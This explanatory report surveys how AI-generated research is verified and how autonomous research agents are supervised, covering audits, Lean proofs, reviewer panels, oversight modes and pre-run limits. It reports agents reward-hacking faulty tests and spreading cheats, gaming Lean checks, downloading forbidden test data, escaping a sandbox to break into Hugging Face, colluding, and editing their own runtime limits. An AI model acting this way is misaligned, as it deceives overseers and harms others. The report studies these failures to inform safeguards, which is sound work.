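Agents can also learn bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents that cheated wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

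In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which normally labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. The table combines results from several experiments with this model.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code that passes the tests is accepted | 33% |
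| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The contrast between 4% and 94% overstates the effect because those agents worked in live teams. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and a team with one cheat in its record was probably working on one of those, so the next agent would have been more likely to cheat anyway. Vaid also ran a controlled version in which the experimenter set how many accepted cheats each agent saw. In that version, one accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

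Rejected cheats may spread because agents can find in the record a way to pass a faulty test that honest code always fails. Agents also copied the same code more often when it was marked as accepted, and in their written reasoning they often gave the acceptance as their reason.

Cheating could carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, so most of the effect depended on having the earlier conversation in context.

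Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest did so 2% of the time. But cheating spread on only one of the two problems. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so a single cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

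Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't prove that all Anthropic models avoid cheating, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments used programming problems that no agent could solve honestly, and in most of the experiments, an experimenter planted the first cheat. Research tasks usually have an honest solution, so agents may be less likely to cheat on them. But research systems often share the features that helped the cheats spread. AutoScientists, for example, has a shared record and judges each change by its score. If a bug let a model see the test answers during training, the model's score would rise, and other agents might build on that model without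 intending to cheat.

Vaid describes a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents in a research swarm noticed a cheat and reported it to the rest of the swarm, but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

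## Checking results before anyone relies on them

A paper can read well even if some of its experiments never ran. Whether a check reveals this depends on what the checker examines. The table lists the main checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Contradictions, missing comparisons, exaggeration | Any difference between the text and the work |
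| Tracing each number to a log | Invented or altered numbers | A real number from the wrong run, or from a bad experiment |
| Rerunning the code | Results that don't reproduce, missing files | A bug or cheat that gives the same result every time |
| Independent reimplementation | Bugs and questionable choices in the original code | Bad data, or a misunderstanding that both versions share |
| Formal proof | Any logical error in a mathematical proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim |
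| Wet-lab test | A biological claim that fails in a real experiment | Different results at other doses, in other cells or in patients |

The last two checks suit different claims, since theorems require proof and claims about whether a drug works require experiments. Ding and colleagues rank checks similarly, putting formal proof first, then tests that run code and physical experiments, and a model's opinion last.

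Outsiders often lack the random seeds or logs they would need to reproduce a run. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with seeds or logs.

### Reading a paper and running its code

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) reports a large experiment in which agents did research and reviewed each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how it worked. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Together, the agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Most of the studies trained or examined fairly small language models,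 so other agents could check the results by running code.

In the final week, one laboratory started a journal with AI referees that read only the text of each submission. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, less than four cents each. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

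An objection was therefore almost no help in telling whether a paper still had the flaw. Someone who rejected every draft that drew an objection would have been right 11 times out of 21, barely better than a coin toss.

The objections were more useful as ideas for tests. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Several criticisms could concern the same study, so these counts don't give the share of studies that were wrong. The results show that referees can suggest what to check, but someone has to run the code to find out which objections matter.

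Reading the code also exposed invalid results. When the journal ran out of credit for its referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor warned the other agents, one of them checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

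Text-only reviewers have other weaknesses. All 21 text-only judges in the experiment failed a sanity check that used text with its words scrambled. Torres notes that people have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures.

### When the numbers are right but the conclusion is wrong

The agents were good at checking numbers. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, and some agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. They could also be candid about failure. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

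They were much worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. This is a basic mistake, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. A trial with ten patients, for example, would probably fail to detect a drug that helps one patient in five. In another case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overused service and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Recomputing the chart from the saved files would not have revealed the error, because it would have produced the same chart.

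The experiment also had two Gemini models score 202 of the agents' studies and matching human preprints on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' studies scored about two points higher on rigour and on how well their claims fitted the evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. These scores are weak evidence because both models assessed only the text.

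Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues found a larger gap when they compared what the papers contained. They examined research on continual learning, which tries to teach models new tasks without making them forget old ones. Of 166 human papers at major conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. The human papers were also more likely than the agents' studies to propose a fix that beat the strongest existing method (76% compared with 11%). The gap with typical human research is probably smaller, because conferences select for novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' studies this way. It is still large enough to suggest that these agents were better at diagnosing problems than at solving them.

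### Google's chain of evidence

Tracing a claim is easier if the system records where the claim came from when it first makes it. Science One, an experimental system from Google Cloud, does this. Its design rests on a rule called the *chain of evidence*, which Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, apply to four kinds of claim:

- A citation must lead to a real paper whose content fits the description.
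- A number must lead to a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment's log.
- A description of a method must match the code.
- A conclusion must follow from other claims that meet these requirements.

Science One takes its references from a database of papers and reads up to 100 papers in full on each topic. It then tries several solutions in parallel and stores their scores. Before drafting the paper, it writes an outline that tags every factual claim with its source, such as line 212 of a log. A program confirms that each source exists and that the main scores match, while a model checks for contradictions and exaggeration. The system checks the claims again after writing the full draft, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning.

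In 15 papers, the final check found 639 numerical claims, and 627 of them were within 5% of the number on the line the writing agent had tagged as the source. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", and at most four were real mismatches. Checking one specific line is much stricter than searching all the files for a number, since almost any number will turn up somewhere. But a false claim can still pass if the tag is wrong, for example if the writing agent tags the line with a competitor's accuracy and reports that number as its own.

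Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers from Science One and four other paper generators. Each system wrote 15 papers about the same five problems in computer systems, such as how to reduce the cost of moving data between cloud servers. The auditors could rerun only 12 of each system's papers because one problem's scores depended on the speed of the hardware.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers whose code broke the task's rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
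|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist (version 2) | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

Some of these failures show why it helps to combine checks. One paper by The AI Scientist reported a score of 25.39, but the code it submitted scored only 22.79 when rerun. The higher score was in the logs because it came from a different version of the code, so looking it up there would not have revealed the mismatch.

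Rerunning an experiment can't detect a cheat that works every time. One task was to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. A DeepScientist program moved values between columns, which improved the score but ruined the table. Only two of the five AI judges that inspected the code flagged it, so the paper counted as clean under the audit's majority rule.

The comparison probably favors Science One, because the same team built the system, designed the audit and adapted the other generators to the tasks. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that The AI Scientist was a poor fit for these tasks, which explains most of its rule violations. People confirmed the problems that the first three checks flagged, but verified only a sample of the judgments about methods.

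The one Science One paper that did not match its code described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model. The code was a simple routing program that never called a language model. Google's announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), uses almost the same phrase as an example of exaggeration by the other systems.

A traceable paper can still be mediocre. An AI reviewer accepted only 6 of Science One's 15 papers and gave them an average soundness score of 2.3 out of 4, often because they lacked comparisons with published methods. Vague praise such as "near-optimal" tends to pass the final check because there is no number to compare it with.

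A stricter check is to have someone write new code from the paper's description, without looking at the original code. This can reveal mistakes that rerunning the original would repeat. Robin's agent, for example, reported a much larger effect for ripasudil than a person who analysed the same data did. But a second analysis can't fix bad data, and a second agent that uses the same model as the first may repeat its mistake.

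### Audit agents and deliberately planted errors

A long run can produce far more logs and code than a person has time to read. DiscoveryAgent, a research system led by a Stanford team, therefore comes with *audit agents*, which take no part in the research. They can access every saved step, and a scientist can ask them where a claim came from or have them reproduce a result.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how well an audit agent finds errors. They took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. The agent then had to identify the altered claims and give evidence from the record. The team repeated the test with five different selections of claims.

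They scored the auditor with F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of the flagged claims that really were altered. *Recall* (*R*) is the share of the altered claims that the auditor flagged. Then

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

If 25 of 50 claims should be flagged, an auditor that flags 25 claims, 24 of them correctly, has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.96. An auditor that flags all 50 has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

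With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the average F1 was 0.965. When the same model had only the report, without the record of the research, its F1 fell to 0.268, well below the score for flagging every claim. An auditor would score about 0.268 if it found four of the 25 altered claims and raised no false alarms. The altered claims were still plausible, so a careful reader had little chance of spotting them from the text alone.

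The organisation of the record also matters. Auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and of an ordinary coding agent, although those records usually contained the evidence. In the Kosmos test, the altered report stated that 58.7% of the stars had measurements in one colour band, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the data summary just pointed to another file for the figure. In the coding agent's report, the team deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. All three auditors missed the deletion.

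These errors were fairly easy to define because each altered claim contradicted something in the record. But if an agent faithfully records a badly designed experiment, nothing in the record will contradict its report. Queen and colleagues say their test measures how well auditors detect errors in research records, not whether the science is correct.

They also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four with audit agents found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four with only the paper and code found one error in total. The first group also had the full research record, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the agents rather than the extra evidence.

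An audit agent also found a real problem in DiscoveryAgent's own work. While developing a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, the system downloaded the test data despite instructions not to. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened, and the researchers went back to the state saved before it, blocked the relevant websites and repeated the rest of the work.

Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to judge a claim. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that classes such claims as unverifiable. It classes other claims as supported, or as "drifted" if the evidence contradicts a necessary part of them.

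### Why AI reviewers share mistakes

When a single AI reviewer is unreliable, a vote among several works well if their mistakes are independent. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven makers and found that their mistakes overlapped heavily.

For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then measured the correlation between the mistakes of each pair of models. It would be 0 if the mistakes were unrelated and 1 if both models always failed on the same items. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

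*n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges like these would barely help, because the formula never rises above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges' vote was correct 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual abilities would have been correct about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

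Using models from different makers helped only slightly. Models from the same maker had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different makers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each maker, those seven were worth 1.9 independent votes, partly because the best models tended to fail on the same difficult items. When the task was to choose the better of two answers, mixing makers helped about twice as much, but the full panel was still worth only two independent votes.

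These were short classification questions, some ambiguous enough for people to disagree, and most of the models were old by late 2026. The numbers may be quite different for reviews of scientific papers, but there are signs of the same problem there. In the alphaXiv experiment, agents running on the same family of models shared blind spots. Torres summarises Yue Shen's account of a protein-design competition in which a separate reviewing agent helped but shared assumptions with the agents it checked.

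Using a reviewer model from another company is still worthwhile, since it takes little extra effort and sometimes catches a mistake. Giving the reviewers different evidence is likely to help more. One reviewer could rerun the code while another reads the cited papers and a third analyses the raw data from scratch. Their agreement would then depend less on how similar the models are.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

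In mathematics, a computer can check an entire proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics.

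If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and the assumptions written into it. It doesn't matter whether a person or an agent wrote the proof, or whether anyone understands it, so mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading 17 million lines of code. They would still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel doesn't check whether those match what the author meant.

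The kernel can also have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a fake proof, a few lines long, that some versions of Lean accepted. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and people can recheck important proofs with the corrected version. Mistakes in the formal statement are probably much more common than kernel bugs.

A small omission can change what a statement means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a textbook theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. One plausible Lean version is false because it leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point. Another is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem. In a pilot study of graduate-level mathematics, an AI system changed the meaning of 19% of the statements it translated into Lean.

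An agent that only has to produce a file Lean accepts may also take shortcuts. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) documents a project in which agents took a new shortcut each time the developers ruled one out. In the first run, all five files were empty, and Lean accepted them because they contained no errors. The developers then required each file to define something, and an agent defined a key concept as "true". After they prohibited such definitions, the next file contained a correct definition but no theorem. A later one stated and proved only half of the theorem.

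A less obvious problem is that a theorem's assumptions can contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a theorem that an AI judge had approved as a faithful translation, although two of its assumptions could never both be true. The project now replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, it didn't depend on the conclusion, so the assumptions are probably contradictory.

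*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested such checks by planting errors in proofs about a game. Lean rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate audit flagged all six theorems that were true only because nothing satisfied their assumptions. Neither check detected any of the six errors in the rules of the game, or the theorems that referred to the wrong goal, so a valid proof about the wrong game can still pass both.

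Readers also need to check which result the Lean code covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to a passage from the same post, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 290 papers had Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the main theorem. One paper's main result was Lech's conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

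The same distinction applies to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which OpenAI disproved in December. Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The proof of a single counterexample doesn't establish that.

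The number of accepted theorems can also be misleading. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a contribution with 21 theorems that Lean had accepted, but the main proof needed none of them and the target theorem remained unproved.

A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations follows a different argument from the accompanying paper. This doesn't undermine the theorem if the formal statement is right, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it themselves.

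Several tools reduce these risks. *AXLE* (2026) keeps the statement in a separate file, rejects any proof that doesn't match it, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. *KAPPA* (2026), which checks proofs in statistics papers, marks a result as conditional if it relies on assumptions the paper doesn't prove, and lists them for a person to check. This is useful because published results can be wrong. During work on *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), an agent found incorrect claims in two of the sources the proof had used.

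### Checking a claim that a drug works

A mathematical proof can be checked in full, but an experiment gives only partial evidence. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts the almost free checks available in mathematics with biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative. If a drug fails in a dish, the researchers may have used the wrong dose or cells, and a drug that succeeds there may still fail in patients. It therefore makes sense to do the cheaper checks first.

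Suppose an agent's report states that "drug Y helps patients with disease X". It cites a trial in which 60% of patients improved on the drug and 30% improved on a placebo. The trial and all its numbers are invented, but a check could go like this:

1. Split the claim into parts. The trial has to exist, both percentages have to be right, and the drug has to be the likely cause of the difference.
2. Open the paper. Confirm that the journal hasn't retracted it, that the patients had disease X, and that "improved" means something that matters to them.
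3. Trace the numbers to the paper's results. The 60% is correct, but the 30% comes from a different measure. The right figure for the placebo is 40%.
4. Rerun the agent's analysis on the trial's data. It gives 24 of 40 patients on the drug and 16 of 40 on the placebo, a difference of 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the result is compatible with no benefit at all.
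5. Give the raw data to an agent that runs on another company's model, without the first agent's code. It finds that each group originally had 50 patients and that the first analysis left out those who stopped treatment early. If none of them improved, the rates are 48% and 32%, and the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 35 points.
6. Decide which physical test would settle the question. An experiment on cells could show whether the drug affects the right protein at a dose that patients can take. Only another trial can show whether patients get better. With about 145 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 points.
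7. Rewrite the claim to fit the evidence: "In one trial of 100 patients, more people improved on drug Y than on a placebo, but the difference could be due to chance." It would be just as wrong to write that the drug doesn't work.

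## Supervising systems that outpace human review

Checking a single claim about drug Y took seven steps. An unattended run can produce hundreds of claims, and the people responsible for it may have time to check only a few.

### The Purdue experiment

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026), Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University reported what happened when they stopped directing their agents. They wrote a statement of scope, which could range from one topic to a whole field. They gave the agents a folder of papers, which the agents had usually collected themselves, and permission to find more and to install software. They then told the agents to make substantial, original and correct contributions and to continue even after finding something publishable.

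The two researchers supplied no scientific ideas or corrections. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and agents running on one company's model checked work from the other's.

By 25 September, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, plus eight proposed programmes of laboratory experiments on catalysts. Only 22 of the 45 papers are complete drafts. One long document summarises another nine, and the remaining 14 exist only as notes. Excluding the notes, the written work comes to 1,699 pages.

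The runs used four $200 subscriptions, which cost $800 a month in total. At per-token prices, the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000.

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and they expect a full review to take months. They judge most of the work to be solid research of ordinary importance but acknowledge that their partial check can't establish how much of the unchecked work is sound.

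The agents made serious mistakes. In one project, they reported certified results for 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later found that the program checking the certificates had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the old results passed, and further work brought the total to 203. No person had looked at the project before the agents corrected it, so nobody knows whether a human reviewer would have noticed the problem.

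### How long a review would take

At five pages an hour, one person would need about 340 hours, or eight and a half weeks of full-time work, to read the 1,699 pages. The notes for the other 14 papers would take additional time.

Besides reading each of the 53 papers and programmes, a reviewer has to check whether it is correct, new and useful. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three working days for each, or about 160 working days in total, which is more than seven months. That is about 1.3 pages an hour, a reasonable pace for dense mathematics. They think the estimate is more likely too low than too high.

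If the agents took about four weeks to write the drafts, two people reading full-time at five pages an hour would fall slightly behind. At the slower pace, keeping up would take eight reviewers and cost about $64,000, assuming a wage of $50 an hour. That is 80 times the monthly price of the subscriptions and four times the metered price of the agents' work.

Other researchers describe the same problem. The Purdue paper cites a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Thang Luong, who led the company's work on the proof-writing system Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. His colleague Vivek Natarajan points out that one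 invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report. Finding it may take a specialist, so a skim by a non-expert offers little protection.

Reviewers can audit a random sample instead of reading everything, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend. If 5% of an agent's claims are wrong, a random sample of 60 claims would contain no errors only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A reviewer who checks 60 claims and finds no errors can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%.

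This assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. In controlled trials of peer review, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors and finds none in 60 claims can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 16%. Reviewers who have the logs and check one claim at a time may do better. Even a good sample can miss a claim that would hurt someone, so each claim about a treatment needs its own check.

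### Three ways to supervise a run

A person can supervise a run by approving it at set points, by watching it and stepping in when necessary, or by setting only the goal and the budget and auditing the results afterwards.

*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes eight points where the owner of a manuscript must give approval before work continues, from the scope and the literature to the final release. Each point has written conditions that block progress, such as a number with no traceable source. AI reviewers can advise the owner but can't approve anything.

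In a citation test, two commercial models invented up to 25% of their references when pressed to cover a topic without special rules. With Paper Pilot's rules, they invented none and marked the gaps in the evidence. This supports the rules, but it doesn't show what the eight human approvals add.

Approvals also take time. If a person takes half a working day to respond at each of eight approval points, the run is on hold for four working days, even if the agents need only one day to do the work. A busy person may also start approving work without reading it. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a system that depends on human sign-off would fill up with reviews that nobody had done.

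A person can monitor a run without holding it up. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) describe a system of 23 specialised agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. In their experience, this usually takes about a thousand prompts, which they aim to reduce to at most ten interventions. The researcher can correct the system while it runs. Earlier versions often kept revising long after the work was good enough, which wasted money and sometimes made the paper worse. The system now limits repetition, and its instructions encourage it to stop and ask for direction when more rounds seem unlikely to help much.

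This arrangement depends on someone noticing a problem in time. That is harder when hundreds of agents work overnight, and cheating can spread between agents before anyone looks at the logs.

Research City, a system from the company Transformer Lab, uses the least direct form of human control. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes about 10,000 agents under one human "mayor". The mayor writes calls for proposals, decides which groups of agents receive them, sets up the AI judges and limits the total computing budget, but nobody assigns tasks. The groups submitted about 150 proposals, of which a few tens received funding. After a call opened, no person needed to act until the first reports came in.

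Some agents specialise in trying to refute other groups' results, and they compete for the same funds. When one group reported a way to train language models with about 30% less computing power, others tested a central part of the claim and disagreed about it. The mayor then opened another call to settle the question. This is a sensible way to deal with doubt when experiments are cheap and harmless, but the papers have not yet had outside review.

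| Form of oversight | What the person does | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval points | Agrees before the run continues | Actions that are hard to undo | Delays, and approval without reading |
| Watching and stepping in | Follows the run and corrects or stops it | Long projects that may change direction | Noticing a problem too late |
| Goals, budgets and audits | Sets the aim and the money, then checks a sample | Cheap work that does little harm if it is wrong | Harm can happen before the audit |

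A project can combine all three. The run on disease X could search the literature limited only by a budget, let a researcher correct the ranking of drugs as it develops, and stop for approval before ordering an experiment.

An agent can also take over approval. In a physics laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo, people built the apparatus and set its operating limits, and a "safety agent" had to approve the experimental design before measurements began. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) reports that another agent, acting as principal investigator, rejected 75 proposed research questions in about 30 hours.

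That agent later rejected an experiment that had met all ten of its accuracy targets, because the control measurements had failed. The signal had been drifting, and it jumped when someone switched on the room lights. The agents revised the procedure, kept the same targets and succeeded on a later attempt. The case shows agents can hold their own work to a standard they set in advance. It is only one study, though, and fixed limits on the equipment restricted the damage a bad decision could do.

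### What human input adds

Gusev and Bernal Neira think their involvement mostly slowed the agents. Earlier in 2026, they built several tools in which they directed the research, suggested papers and checked each result before the work moved on, so the agents kept stopping to wait for them. When the two researchers withdrew, the agents produced more in a day than the supervised tools ever had.

This is believable evidence of how much time the agents had spent waiting. It is weaker evidence that human judgment adds nothing, because the researchers abandoned most of their software at the same time, and the models had improved since the work began. The comparison also measures how much the agents produced, and people have checked only part of that output.

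Other evidence suggests that people can improve the work. Abdelmoneum and colleagues cite Agent Laboratory, an earlier research system whose developers found that human guidance led to better research. At Agents4Science, papers with more human involvement were accepted more often, though the numbers were small. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, people decided when to move agents to the main problem.

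An expert's choices aren't always better than an agent's. In Google DeepMind's account of Co-Scientist's liver fibrosis test, Stanford researcher Gary Peltz also picked two drugs himself, based on his reading and decades of experience. Neither helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's three drugs did. Five drugs are too few to show whether experts or agents choose better in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that a person's correction will improve a run.

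People probably help most when they know something the agents can't find. A doctor might know that patients with disease X can't swallow tablets, or that a colleague's unpublished trial of a drug failed. This information is most useful before the agents start, or when they are choosing between directions. Having the doctor approve every search is much less useful.

### Limits to set before a run

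Setting limits in advance matters because agents can leave their intended environment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026, the company's agents left theirs during an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to.

The agents in the Purdue experiment had full access to the machine they ran on, and Gusev and Bernal Neira admit they gave security too little thought. They recommend running agents on a separate machine or in an isolated environment, restricting their credentials, and keeping them away from live systems that other people depend on. The table applies this advice, and some further limits, to the run on disease X.

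| Limit | Setting for the run on disease X | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine | A computer with only this project's files | Damage to other work, or theft of private data |
| Narrow credentials | Read-only access to named databases; no email or purchasing accounts | Actions the task doesn't require |
| Spending cap | One million tokens, with a limit that the model provider enforces | An unexpectedly large bill |
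| Complete logs | Every brief, message, tool call and payment, in storage the agents can't edit | Mistakes that nobody can trace |
| Stop command | One command that halts every agent, which someone has tested beforehand | Sub-agents that continue after the lead agent stops |
| Human approval | A named person for each experiment, purchase and publication | Harm that is difficult to reverse |

The machine or the harness should enforce these limits, because an agent can easily ignore an instruction in a prompt. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which agents colluded severely in 50% of runs. Enforced rules reduced that share to 5.6%, while a written instruction not to collude made no reliable difference. The AI Scientist also edited the limits on its own running time.

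A fixed subscription caps spending because the agents have to wait when they reach the plan's limit. That limit set the pace of the Purdue runs. On a metered account with no cap, agents given the same instruction not to stop would have run up a bill about 19 times as high.

Internet access is harder to restrict, because agents need it to find papers. Operators could let the agents collect the literature first and then disconnect them, or allow connections only to a short list of databases. The agents would miss papers outside these sources, but they would have fewer ways to affect anyone else.

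OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now handles these problems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models test the barriers by trying to get out. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do. If one of these models gets online, its work stops automatically and the security team receives an alert.

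OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a program of the same name that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the program itself fails, which is important because a broken program can't be relied on to carry out a stop command.

The 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to stop the run, so they don't include the time needed to notice the problem. At the average pace of the Navier–Stokes run, agents would write about 14 million more tokens in that time. Most of that would be harmless text, but it could include commands that affect other systems.

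These limits can still fail. OpenAI had tightened network access and permissions in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, a configuration error still gave a research model limited internet access. Monitors detected it, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The case supports using several safeguards at once, since monitoring caught a failure in the access restrictions.

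A small laboratory can use a simpler method. If its agents use a model over the internet, it can cancel their access key, which prevents every agent from choosing another step. It can then shut down the machine, in case a program an agent started is still running. The laboratory should test both measures before the real run. It also helps if the harness saves its progress regularly, as Abdelmoneum and colleagues' harness does, because people will be more willing to stop a run they can resume.

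Stopping the agents won't cancel an order they have already placed with a laboratory or remove a paper that others have downloaded. A person should therefore approve each order and publication in advance, even in a run that needs no other supervision.

### When the goal is biological

To develop a treatment for a viral infection, scientists may need to understand how the virus enters cells or why some strains make people more ill. The same knowledge might help someone cause harm, so researchers call such work *dual-use*.

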